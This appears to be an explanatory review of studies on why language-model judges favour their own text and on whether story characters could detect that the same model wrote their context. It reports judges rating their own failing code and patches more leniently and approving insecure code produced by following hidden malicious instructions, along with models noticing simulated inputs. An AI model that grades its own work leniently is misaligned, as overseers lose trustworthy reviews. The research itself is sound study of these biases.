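These models favored AI text in general far more than their own. But all five date from 2024 or earlier, and the descriptions they judged drew on the same facts about each item. In the medical study, every model wrote its answer from its own knowledge, so a judge could favor an answer because the content matched the judge's own knowledge. Żatuchin's analysis of a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues is consistent with this. Four models chose between retrieved passages and passages that models had written from memory, so a model's own passage also matched its existing knowledge. The premium for a model's own text was 0.148, about eight times as large as for the descriptions.

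## Does recognizing their own text make models favor it?

A judge may favor its own text because it recognizes it, but other causes could produce the same bias. The table gives four explanations and, for each, a change that should weaken the preference if that explanation is right.

| Explanation | Why the judge favors its own text | What should weaken the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | It can tell that it wrote the text | Making the text harder to recognize |
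| Familiarity | It finds the text predictable, and it likes predictable text by anyone | Comparing the text with equally predictable text by others |
| Perceived quality | It thinks the text is better, and it claims text that it thinks is better | Comparing the text with text it considers equally good |
| Belief | It thinks it wrote the text, rightly or wrongly | Telling it that someone else wrote the text |

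More than one of these can be true. Recognition and belief differ only when a judge is wrong about who wrote a text, so experiments that deliberately mislead judges are especially useful for telling the two apart.

### Training judges to recognize their own summaries

If recognition causes self-preference, a judge that learns to recognize its own text should also favor it more. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by training separate versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 2, 10 and 500 examples. Each example showed a news article with two summaries, one by the model and one by a human or another model, and identified the model's own. After 500 examples, both models recognized their own summaries more than 90 percent of the time.

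They then asked each version which of two summaries was better. Across versions, self-preference rose roughly in a straight line with self-recognition. The pattern held even when they trained a model on one news collection and tested it on the other.

Any training might have had this effect, so Panickssery and colleagues also trained both models on unrelated tasks. Three concerned the summaries' length, number of vowels and readability. In another, the models learned to always answer "1", and in another, to answer at random. These versions fell on the same line as the rest, which they take as a sign that the training procedure had not distorted the result.

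The control tasks offer limited reassurance. A model that always answers "1" must score exactly 0.5 on both recognition and preference, because the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. A model that answers randomly also scores about 0.5 on both. A model trained on length might pick the longer summary whichever question it gets, so its two scores would move together even if it had learned nothing about authorship. Panickssery and colleagues reply that length can be a real clue to authorship, in which case using it is a form of recognition.

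They also checked whether training had improved the models' summaries, which would justify the models' preference for their own, and found that it had not. Judges' average preference for the trained models' summaries over the originals was 0.46, where 0.5 means no preference, excluding a few versions whose writing had broken down. But training could still have changed which summaries a model rates as good.

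The models' answers before training suggest that something other than recognition links the two judgments. On the BBC summaries, a model's confidence that it had written a summary correlated with its confidence that the summary was better. Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and 0.73 for Llama 2, even though Llama 2 could barely recognize its own summaries. Its answers would correlate this way if it labeled whichever summary it rated higher as its own.

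Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation across trained models cannot prove that recognizing their own text causes models to prefer it. The correlation shows that the same training can change both.

### Training judges to claim another model's text

St. Amand and colleagues ran a stronger test, in which the judging task differed from the training task. They trained three models to pick out their own text, then used these models as judges on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge ranked answers from all the models, including its own from before the training.

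They also tested the two models they had trained to claim another model's text as their own. They reasoned that if the original training had only made the judges more sensitive to style, training them to claim another model's text should not make them prefer that text. The table shows how far the claimed text rose on average in the judge's ranking after training on pairs of texts in the user turn.

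| Judge | Text it learned to claim | Places gained by that text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Its own | 0.76 |
| Qwen 3.0 30B | Its own | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B's | 1.14 |
| Qwen 3.0 30B | GPT-OSS 120B's | 0.33 |

The largest gain went to text that the judge had not written. A judge can therefore favor text it has learned to label as its own, even when another author wrote it. This fits the belief explanation better than one based on true recognition.

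A simpler interpretation is that the training rewarded the judge for choosing a certain style, and that this habit carried over to the ranking. This could happen without the judge learning anything about authorship. Researchers could test this by training a model to pick out the same style with a neutral question, such as which answer came from "model B", and checking whether its rankings shift as much.

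The third model, Llama 3.1 8B, instead ranked its own answers lower after training in five of seven conditions. But when choosing the better of two texts, it picked its own 31 percentage points more often than before training, averaged across conditions. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that the drop in rank is noise, or that such a small model has trouble applying what it learned about pairs to a longer ranking.

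The effect on the other two models also depended on how closely the training resembled the judging. After training on single texts, they ranked their own answers only 0.14 and 0.37 places higher. Training with texts in the assistant turn, or from domains other than open-ended chat, had weaker and less consistent effects. St. Amand and colleagues did not check whether the new rankings were more or less accurate than the old ones.

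### Disguising a judge's own answer

Training a judge can change it in many ways at once, a problem that altering the text avoids. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and explain their choices. The models then judged pairs of answers in which only one was correct. Mahbub and Feng focused on pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong.

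Researchers replaced two words in the judge models' explanations with synonyms. In a check of 500 examples, human raters found the original and altered versions equal in quality. But the judges became worse at recognizing the altered answers as their own, and less likely to prefer them. The same changes had a smaller effect on judges that had written neither answer, so a loss of quality cannot explain most of the result.

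This is some of the most direct evidence that recognition matters, but familiarity could also explain it. Mahbub and Feng borrowed the idea from detectors such as DetectGPT, which rely on small changes to a model's text making it noticeably less predictable to that model. Replacing two words with synonyms could therefore make an answer less familiar to the model that wrote it in particular, and that alone might make the model favor it less.

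In a second experiment, each judge rewrote the rival's answer in its own words, so that both answers had the judge's style. Mahbub and Feng expected this to reduce self-preference further, but the judges identified their original answers as their own more often and preferred them more strongly. Once the styles matched, the judges seem to have claimed and preferred the answer they agreed with. This is good evidence that perceived quality is a common cause of self-recognition and self-preference. But the effect of rewriting may depend on the details, since Żatuchin reports that *Beyond the Surface* cut self-preference by a third to a half by putting both answers into one style.

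Mahbub and Feng also swapped the explanations to test the effect of style against that of agreement with the judge's own answer. They paired the judge's wrong choice with an explanation by the rival, and the rival's correct choice with one by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct choice when its explanation was their own, while the two weaker judges became more likely to stay with their original choice.

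### Is familiarity enough?

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that LLM judges prefer text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. Judges would then favor their own text simply because it tends to have low perplexity for them. To test this, Wataoka and colleagues took pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared and grouped them by how much the answers differed in perplexity. They then compared the judge's choices with people's choices in each group.

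Most of the six open models tested favored the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. For a given difference in perplexity, four of the six were about as likely to choose an answer they had written as one they hadn't. In later tests, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also preferred low perplexity more strongly than people did, even though they had written none of the answers.

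Wataoka and colleagues measured perplexity but did not change it, so something related to it could be causing the self-preference. For example, a judge may find an answer predictable because it agrees with what the answer says. One of the six models, oasst-pythia-12b, also favored low perplexity more than people did but slightly underrated its own answers, which the theory does not predict. The analysis left out GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference in their data, because its perplexities were not available.

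Pombal and colleagues tested the theory on newer models by comparing outputs with similar perplexity. They again divided how often a judge wrongly passes its own failed outputs by how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. If familiarity fully explained the judge's preference for its own outputs, this ratio should be about 1 when both sets of outputs are equally predictable.

For the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio across nine open models was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench's programming problems, 1.03 on HealthBench's medical conversations and 0.94 on IFEval's simple instructions. Familiarity therefore does not seem to explain the bias on code, although the judges' own outputs could still have been more predictable than the others within that quarter. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable ratios.

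Pombal and colleagues also asked the same nine judges whether they had written each output. The table gives the ratios for outputs that a judge had written, split by the judge's answer.

| Benchmark | Judge said it wrote the output | Judge said it did not |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On code, the judges were lenient only toward outputs they claimed as their own. The difference between claimed and unclaimed outputs was smaller on HealthBench and within the margin of error on IFEval. Recognition could explain this pattern, but so could perceived quality, because a judge that mistakes broken code for working code may be more likely both to pass it and to claim it. The comparison covers only the judges' own outputs, so it can't show whether true authorship matters. Testing that would require checking whether judges are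 equally lenient toward other models' failures that they wrongly claim.

The ratio also varied with output length. On code, with all 12 judges included, it was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Pombal and colleagues suggest that long outputs are harder to evaluate.

### Telling judges who wrote a text

The belief explanation is the easiest to test, because researchers can change only what they tell the judge about a text's author. Panickssery and colleagues showed models pairs of summaries with the source labels either correct or swapped. On the BBC summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled as their own, even when the label was false. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the CNN/DailyMail summaries or for Llama 2.

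Labels that name a model may also affect scores through the model's reputation. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the label "Claude" raised scores across three judges and the label "Gemini" lowered them. They therefore used only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model".

They also avoided differences in writing style by having ten models choose from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters. Each model made 30 selections of 20 items. A simple classifier correctly identified the model behind 51 percent of the selections, compared with 10 percent by chance, so their choices were distinctive even though the models had written none of the words.

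Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. This advantage disappeared once Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81 percent of those two judges' ratings fell on two neighboring scores. Chae and colleagues take the disappearance of the advantage as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a judge's own choices should be the most familiar to it. But Wataoka and colleagues' theory concerns predictable wording, which Chae and colleagues deliberately removed from their experiment.

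Next, Chae and colleagues paired one of a judge's own selections with one by another model that the judge had scored about equally without labels. The judge then scored each selection under both labels, from 1 to 7.

| Who made the selection | Average score, labeled as the judge's own | Average score, labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

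The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, while the true source made almost no difference. Little can be concluded from the second result, because the researchers had matched the selections for quality. The effect of the label is strong evidence that a judge's belief about the source can affect its scores, since the judge scored the same selection each time.

Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised their scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered them for selections labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labeled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labeled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but by less when the selection was labeled as its own.

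In a test on research proposals, labeling a proposal as the judge's own had mixed effects. On a ten-point scale, the label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Attribution can affect models' answers as well as their scores. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models arguments against their answers. All seven changed their answers more often, by an average of 7.1 percentage points, when the prompt attributed the argument to the model's own earlier output. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested how models respond to their own names rather than their own text. Some models lost their preference for themselves when the researchers used them through an API, where they apparently lacked information about which model they were. The preference returned when the researchers supplied that information.

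### When the text is in the judge's own turn

Models often judge their own work without any label, as when a coding agent reviews a patch it has just written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten models rated the same actions when they appeared either in a user's message in a new conversation or in the assistant turn, as something the model had just done.

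The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it was in their own turn. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve code that the model had made insecure by following malicious instructions hidden in the files. The bias was strongest for bad work. When GPT-5 rated its own software patches in a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn and to 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same reply. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if they appeared in its own turn.

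The judge saw the same work in each position, so quality and style cannot explain these shifts. Position alone cannot explain them either, because the bias on code was much weaker, and often absent, when another model had written the patch. The bias was strongest when the judge had actually written the work and saw it in its own turn. G. and Lindsey found a similar pattern in their entropy experiments, where the gap between a model's own text and other models' text was widest in the assistant turn.

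Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognize their own answers in some way. Their experiments measured ratings, not recognition, so the judges may have been reacting to their own text without being able to say they had written it. One exception was a set of risky computer tasks, in which judges became more lenient toward actions placed in their own turn even though none had produced those actions.

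Stating who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the judge, another model or nobody as the author. Chae and colleagues did find an effect of labels, but it was also small, at 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Both studies are consistent with labels having a modest effect, and Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that presenting a patch in the model's own turn can have a much larger one.

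### Which explanations can hold together?

Perceived quality and belief about authorship are both well-supported explanations, and they are compatible. Judges tend to claim they wrote text that they consider better, and telling them that a text is their own can make them rate it higher. Neither explanation is complete, because perceived quality doesn't account for the effect of labels, and judges also become more lenient when their work is moved into their own turn of the conversation, which doesn't depend on what they are told.

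Familiarity could contribute to any of the other explanations, because predictable text may seem better or seem like something the judge would write. The evidence for true recognition is strongest when a model's work appears in its own turn of the conversation. In other settings, no experiment has changed how well a judge recognizes its text without also changing how familiar the text is or which style the judge has learned to choose.

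Models that recognize their own text do not always favor it. GPT-4 could often recognize its own summaries, but Roytburg and colleagues found that it did not favor them unfairly.

Preference alone is therefore weak evidence of recognition. In the product comparisons that Żatuchin reanalyzed, models preferred their own descriptions to human ones 78.8 percent of the time, and preferred other models' descriptions to human ones 77.5 percent of the time. Learning that a judge preferred a model-written description to the human one would therefore raise the odds that the judge wrote it by about 2 percent (78.8/77.5 ≈ 1.02).

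## Could a character detect that the same model wrote its context?

A character in a generated story has no senses of its own. Only the text so far and the network's processing of that text can influence its next line. So saying that a character detects who wrote its surroundings means that the lines or choices the model generates for it depend on a signal of authorship.

A character's words and actions cannot depend directly on who wrote the context, because the network computes the same predictions from the same tokens whether the model or a person wrote them. The character can respond only to features that are more common in the model's text than in other text. Evidence of detection would therefore have to come from many stories, with the character speaking or acting differently in those that the model wrote.

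*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers a stricter standard. Lindsey counts a model's report about its internal state as introspective only if the report is accurate and would have changed if the state had been different. The model must also have represented the state internally before describing it, and must not have worked it out by reading its own earlier output. A character that recognized the model's style in its surroundings would fail the last requirement, but it would still have detected something about who wrote them. For characters, accuracy and causal dependence seem enough.

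The full claim requires six things to be true:

- The surrounding text carries a trace of its author.
- The network registers the trace.
- It does so while voicing someone other than the assistant.
- The character's words can draw on what the network registers.
- The signal points to this model, and not to a sibling or to AI text in general.
- The signal separates text the model is generating now from an old transcript by the same model.

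The evidence is good at the top of this list and gets thinner further down. The last condition fails as a matter of logic.

### Traces in fiction

Generated stories carry traces of at least the lab whose model wrote them. In the experiment by Desai and colleagues, the detectors' explanations included some habits that a character could plausibly notice. GPT's stories have clipped, sparse dialogue. Claude's narrators correct themselves mid-sentence and repeat a word for emphasis. Gemini gives invented people the same few common names. Other habits exist only on the page, such as Gemini's mix of curly and straight quotation marks. Although the network processes both kinds of habit, a detective in the story could remark on the suspects' names but not on the punctuation around their speech.

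Post-trained models also have lower entropy on their own text than on other models' text. G. and Lindsey found this even without chat formatting, which a novel would normally lack too. But the texts were answers to questions such as how airplanes stay in the sky, and nobody appears to have run the comparison on fiction.

The base models of Llama and OLMo 3 showed no such gap, which matters because people also write stories with base models. *implications of predicting the next token*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect this could change. When the training data includes generated text, a model can predict the next word more easily if it recognizes that a text came from a process like itself. The more such text there is, the more strongly training favors this ability. The argument is sound, but whatever AI text these two base models read in pretraining was not enough to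 produce an entropy gap.

### Pirates, scientists and the default assistant

G. and Lindsey ran two experiments to find out whether the entropy effect belongs only to the assistant character.

In one experiment, researchers repeated their comparison of five models reading each other's answers, but used a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) to give writer and reader the same persona, first a pirate and then a scientist. With both personas, each model again had its lowest entropy on its own text. If the models had been reacting only to the default assistant's manner, the effect should have disappeared when all five wrote as pirates.

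In the other experiment, a single model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, wrote text under each of eight personas, including the default assistant, and then read each text under every persona. The table combines the two experiments.

| Writer and reader | Entropy while reading |
|---|---|
| Same model, default assistant both times | Lowest |
| Same model, same other persona both times | Slightly higher |
| Same model, two different personas | Higher again |
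| Two different models, same persona | Higher than on the reader's own text, by an amount that varies with the models |

When the base model read the same texts, the effect of persona was much weaker.

The network therefore still reacts to its own text when the voice changes, which is the best evidence for the third condition. But the results for mismatched personas complicate the idea that the signal tracks authorship. Llama had written all the text in that experiment, yet its entropy still rose when it played a scientist reading text it had written as a pirate. The signal seems to track how well a text fits what the model would write in its current role. This is consistent with G. and Lindsey's view that likelihood and familiarity both lower entropy. The default assistant would have the lowest entropy because its text is both likely and familiar.

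Part of this problem doesn't arise in a novel, because the model continues a single text, including the narrator, the suspects and the detective, under one set of instructions. A change of speaker is therefore not a change of role in this experiment's sense. The mismatch would return if someone pasted in a chapter that the model had written under different instructions.

A prompted persona still differs from a character in a story. G. and Lindsey's pirate was the only speaker in the assistant turn, where it answered a user's questions. A detective in a novel appears alongside a narrator and other speakers, and may have only a few lines in a chapter. The pirate could also use anything the assistant knows, whereas a detective in 1934 would not know what a language model is. Most importantly, entropy is a property of the network's predictions, and G. and Lindsey did not examine whether anything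 the pirate said depended on who had written the text.

When G. later asked the same Llama model directly about authorship, it assigned almost no probability to having written its own pirate summaries. So a model can react to text in a pirate's voice even if, in a different setting, it rates itself as very unlikely to have written such text.

### From the network to the character's lines

A network can hold information that a character lacks. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that can voice Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training rewards the model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to have Alice lie or to switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know. By the same logic, a model may register that it wrote the preceding text and still write a detective who shows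 no sign of knowing this, as a good portrayal would require.

Information can also leak the other way, from the assistant's preferences into text the model writes as the user. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message that promised to set a task based on a coin flip but broke off just before the result. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the assistant likes, and tails meant a plan for poisoning a city's water, which it strongly dislikes. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favored the outcome the assistant would prefer, while its base model typically gave heads and tails about equal probability.

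The model was writing the user's words here, but one of the assistant's preferences still influenced them. This is some of the best evidence that a detective's lines could reflect a signal the detective has no reason to have. But the preference was strong, and post-training had reinforced it. A slight difference in the model's certainty about the next word may not affect a character's lines in the same way.

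Even the default assistant rarely mentions such signals. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, models that could detect inserted text when asked almost never remarked on it without being asked, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. In one example, an earlier assistant reply boasted about identity theft and phone cloning. When asked to continue, Opus 4.5 said that these were not things it would say. The content revealed the insertion, since a boast about fraud would be out of character whoever had written it. Similarly, if a detective character objected to a line that didn't sound like him, a reader would learn only that the line was out of character.

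The genre also affects whether a speaker mentions being an AI. In *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a partly trained model wrote diary entries. When it wrote as itself, 1 entry in 25 contained AI vocabulary, and when it wrote as a fictional AI, 12 in 25 had AI content. The paper argues that the context determines who "I" stands for, and that it does not refer to the model. A diary normally belongs to a person, so the model wrote as one. If this is right, a detective's "I" will stand for the detective even when the surrounding prose closely resembles the model's own.

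The closest thing to evidence from inside stories is anecdotal. *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3 by a pseudonymous researcher, Janus. With the right prompts, characters gradually began to suspect that some kind of fiction engine was writing them, and sometimes made good guesses about what GPT-3 was like. According to Janus, this happened most often after the model made a mistake, such as giving a Victorian character a cell phone.

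These characters were right, but probably not because they had recognized the model's writing. According to the post, the model treats the text as if a person had written it and infers why a person would put a phone in a Victorian story. One good reason is that the story is about people who discover that their world is fake. The model's training data includes many such stories, so it can continue this one in the same way. A human author who put the phone in deliberately could get the same continuation. The prompts also encouraged the theme, and nobody counted how often characters said such things in comparable stories by people.

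Assistants sometimes do something similar by remarking, unprompted, that their input looks simulated. Nadeau, in *AI pulls back the curtain*, suspects that this can happen with realistic inputs but knows only of cases where the input was obviously fake. Models also make such remarks about real inputs and miss some simulated ones. Nadeau reasonably argues that these errors do not cancel out the correct remarks. But because of them, a single correct remark, by an assistant or a detective, is weak evidence.

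### A detective with two authors

Suppose a person writes the first three chapters of a detective novel set in 1934, and a post-trained model continues it at temperature 1. The detective appears in both parts.

The relation between surprise and entropy changes where the human and model chapters meet. In the model's chapters, the average surprise of the words equals the average entropy of the model's predictions. In the human chapters the two can differ, and the average surprise may be somewhat higher. The network has some of the information it would need to detect this change, since Llama's activations contain readable estimates of surprise and of recent entropy. But Llama's estimate of its own entropy barely affected its predictions.

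The amount of text the network would need depends on how far the human's words exceed the expected surprise. Suppose the difference between surprise and entropy has a standard deviation of 2 nats across tokens, and tokens are independent. The average difference over n tokens then has a standard error of 2/√n. If the human's words exceed the expected surprise by an average of d nats per token, the network would need at least (4/d)² tokens for that excess to reach two standard errors.

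| Human excess surprise per token | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 nats | about 180 |
| 0.1 nats | 1,600 |
| 0.05 nats | 6,400 |

The smaller values may be more realistic, since Bao and colleagues found that human text was, on average, about as surprising to models as their predictions implied. Style would then be a better guide to authorship than this comparison.

After the join, the detective's lines could change in several ways:

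- **His speech drifts toward the model's habits.** If the model is GPT, he might become terser. The lines then carry the trace, but they don't respond to it.
- **He remarks on a change in story terms.** For example, he says that everyone in the house has started to talk alike, and concludes that the suspects have rehearsed their alibis. This would count as detection if such remarks were more common after the model's pages than after other authors' pages on the same events. In a single novel, it is just a plausible clue.
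- **He says that someone is writing him.** This would be the most striking line and probably the least informative, because it is a familiar twist that human authors also use.

Setting the novel in 1934 may do little to hide its author. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text was human because it contained a date from before language models existed. On human texts that an AI had rewritten or polished, Opus judged the prose correctly 80 percent of the time overall, but only 35 percent of the time when it used this argument. Yet when the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, at most 4 of Opus's verdicts on the prose changed. Opus therefore seems to have used the date mostly to justify mistakes it would have made anyway.

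### Temperature and shared pages

The detective's model has no direct record of the temperature used to sample the earlier pages. The earlier example of a three-token language, where the reader's entropy is 0.80 nats, shows why that matters.

| Source of the text | Average surprise (nats) | Difference from entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The model at temperature 0.5 | 0.49 | −0.32 |
| The model at temperature 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
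| The model at temperature 1.5 | 0.99 | +0.18 |
| The other author | 1.25 | +0.45 |

At a low temperature, the point where the model's text begins is easier to find, because the prose suddenly becomes more predictable than expected. But clichés and famous passages are also unusually predictable, so predictability is as much a sign of conventional text as of the model's writing. At a high temperature, the model's own text starts to resemble someone else's, so the surroundings of a detective in a novel sampled at 1.5 would look partly foreign to the model that wrote them.

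Evidence can also cancel out when a text has more than one author. In the same example, 100 tokens by the model give an average of 18.4 nats of evidence that the model is the author, and 100 tokens by the other author give an average of 19.2 nats against it. Either passage alone would be nearly conclusive, but adding up the evidence over both leaves 0.8 nats against the model, or odds of about two to one. To use the evidence, the network would have to keep separate totals for different parts of the text, without being told where the author changes.

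In real collaboration, people and models edit each other's sentences. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly judged the prose of 97 percent of entirely AI-written texts, but only 81 percent of those in which an AI had written up or polished a person's ideas. Some of those edits were very light. It is also unknown whether the entropy effect persists in such mixed text.

### From "this reads like model text" to "I am being generated"

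Suppose the detective does respond to the style of the page. Several more steps separate that from knowing his own situation.

A familiar style may belong to another model. Even the best detectors almost never identified a recent model correctly, and they attributed nearly all of Kimi K3's stories, articles and op-eds to Claude. The detective would probably respond in much the same way if a related model had written his surroundings.

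The model that wrote the detective's surroundings also may not be the one writing him. A person could write all his dialogue and leave the descriptions to the model, or the reverse. In the example, a person created the detective and wrote his first three chapters, so if he said that the same model wrote him, this would be false of most of what he had said by then.

Finally, nothing in the text shows when the model wrote it. Suppose the model finishes a chapter on Monday, and on Tuesday someone pastes the whole conversation, unchanged, into a new session and asks for the detective's next line. The network has the same tokens as on Monday, so it gives every possible line the same probability, and nothing the detective says can reflect the chapter's age. Checking the text against an earlier plan doesn't help, because the network recomputes the same plan from the same tokens. If the person leaves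 out the original instructions, the chapter may fit its new context less well, but that is a sign of the changed prompt, not of age.

If the detective said "I am being generated", he would be right, because the model would be generating those words. But the model generates every new line he speaks, including "I am made of flesh and blood". His claim to be generated is evidence of detection only if the model is more likely to produce it when the surrounding text shows signs that the same model wrote it.

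*Taken out of context* (2023) describes what is missing as self-locating knowledge. In its example, Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia so extreme that he cannot remember who he is. He could know many facts about Brad Pitt without applying them to himself. Similarly, a model could know how developers train and test models like it without acting on the fact that it is one. A detective character could conclude that a language model wrote the letters in his case, and even explain how such models work, without concluding anything about himself.

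The model's plans could give a character better evidence than style that the same model wrote its context. The network might settle on what is behind a locked door before anyone opens it, much as Llama seems to settle on a food before naming one. If the model then writes the next page, that object will usually be behind the door. If another author would choose the same object one time in ten, three such matches would favor the model by about a thousand to one, even without evidence from style. If the other author is a sibling model that makes the same choice half the time, three matches would favor the model by only about eight to one. Matches would show that the scenery and the plan come from similar sources, which is closer to what the character would need to know. Experiments have found that assistants make such comparisons when asked about their own replies, but have not found this in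 characters.

### Three views of what a character could know

Researchers disagree about how a model relates to the characters it voices, and the main views lead to different expectations about the detective.

On the simulator view, which G. and Lindsey trace to Janus and to Shanahan and colleagues, a language model can produce any number of characters but has no identity of its own. The simulator is the base model together with the program that samples from it. Shanahan and colleagues write that the simulator has no beliefs or goals, "not even simulated versions". The view fits base models well, since neither of the two that G. and Lindsey tested showed an entropy gap.

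Even a recent post-trained model can behave like a simulator outside a chat. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat markers, and it continued them as part of a computer file. If the simulator view is right, the detective will say what a detective like him would say in that kind of book. He will suspect an author when the plot calls for it, about as often when the model wrote the preceding page as when a person did.

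G. and Lindsey's enaction view holds that post-training changes this, because a model that acts as the assistant can benefit from recognizing its own words. They suggest that entropy can be thought of as the added difficulty of simulating anyone other than itself. As this predicts, entropy in the persona results is lowest for the default assistant and higher for every other combination. On this view, a detective would be a role distinct from the model itself, and any sign of recognition should weaken as the role becomes less like the assistant. But familiarity with the assistant's voice would produce the same order, since post-training includes far more text in that voice than in a pirate's.

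Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They cite research showing that models represent the assistant's traits with the same internal features they use for people and fictional characters. On this view, the assistant is something like a character in a generated story. If so, at least one character can already recognize some of its own text, and the question is whether others can too. The coin flip suggests that some of the assistant's traits spread to other voices.

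Marks and colleagues leave open what, if anything, lies behind the assistant. At one extreme, the network has goals of its own and uses the assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like a simulation engine, which controls the characters no more than the laws of physics control people. An intermediate possibility is that one persona acts out another. An actor faithful to its role might recognize the model's writing on every page and still portray a detective in 1934 as unaware of it, because a real detective of that time would be.

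The entropy gap and the coin flip are evidence against a pure simulator account of post-trained models, since a model that had only learned to predict text should show neither. They don't distinguish between the other two views, which are compatible because a model could identify more closely with the assistant than with other characters and still have learned the assistant from the same set of characters.

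### A direct test

A search found no controlled experiments on whether characters inside stories can detect their author, but the methods for such a test already exist.

The experiment would use human stories published after the model's training data ends, so that the model cannot have memorized them. Researchers would cut each story shortly before a character speaks and summarize the next thousand words. Several authors, including the tested model, would then write that passage from the summary, so that the events stay the same and only the writing differs. The tested model would write the character's next lines after each version, and researchers would compare the lines that follow its own passage with those that follow the others.

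| Author of the comparison passage | What a difference in the character's lines would show |
|---|---|
| The original human author | The character responds to AI text, or to something that goes with it |
| A model from another lab | The response is narrower than "an AI wrote this" |
| A sibling model | The response depends on something particular to the tested model |
| The tested model, with its whole earlier session pasted in unchanged | A fault in the setup, such as hidden tags, since the probabilities should be identical |

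Researchers could count unprompted remarks about authorship, but these would probably be very rare. If such remarks followed 1 percent of the passages the model wrote and 0.2 percent of the other passages, a reliable comparison would need about 1,500 stories per condition.

A choice inside the story would be a more sensitive test. For example, the detective could find two unsigned notes describing the same room, one written by the tested model and one by another author, and have to decide which came from whoever is behind the events in the house. The notes would need to be equally good, since models tend to claim the better text, and their order would need to vary. It would take about 190 choices to distinguish a true accuracy of 60 percent from the 50 percent expected by guessing, and about 780 to distinguish 55 percent.

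A correct choice would show only that the detective could match one piece of writing to another. To test whether he connects the writing with himself, a second version could ask which note he might have written. After each story, the researchers would step out of the fiction and ask the assistant who wrote the passage. They would also record the network's entropy while it read. If the assistant answers correctly and the entropy differs, but the detective's choices are random, the network has detected who wrote the passage, but the role has kept this information out of the character's lines.

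With an open model, researchers could then test for a causal link by removing a direction related to authorship from the activations while the model writes the detective's lines, and seeing whether his choices return to chance. Removing random directions instead would show whether the change had merely made the model worse at writing fiction. In the locked-door version, they could replace the cached entries for the scene leading up to it, as G. and Lindsey did with the question about food, and see whether the detective begins to treat the model's own description as out of place.

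The test should control for two other influences. Stories about artificial worlds should be a separate group, because their characters will talk about their author no matter who wrote the story. Errors, such as a cell phone in Victorian London, should be equally common in all versions, or the test will measure how characters react to errors rather than whether they recognize the author.

One detective's failure to detect that the same model wrote his context would be weak evidence about characters in general. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that researchers can test a model only by having it simulate something, so saying that a model cannot do a task means only that nobody has found a simulated entity that can. The test should therefore also include a present-day programmer, a fictional AI, and the default assistant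 appearing in the story under its own name. If even the assistant fails in the story, the obstacle is probably the story format rather than anything specific to the detective.
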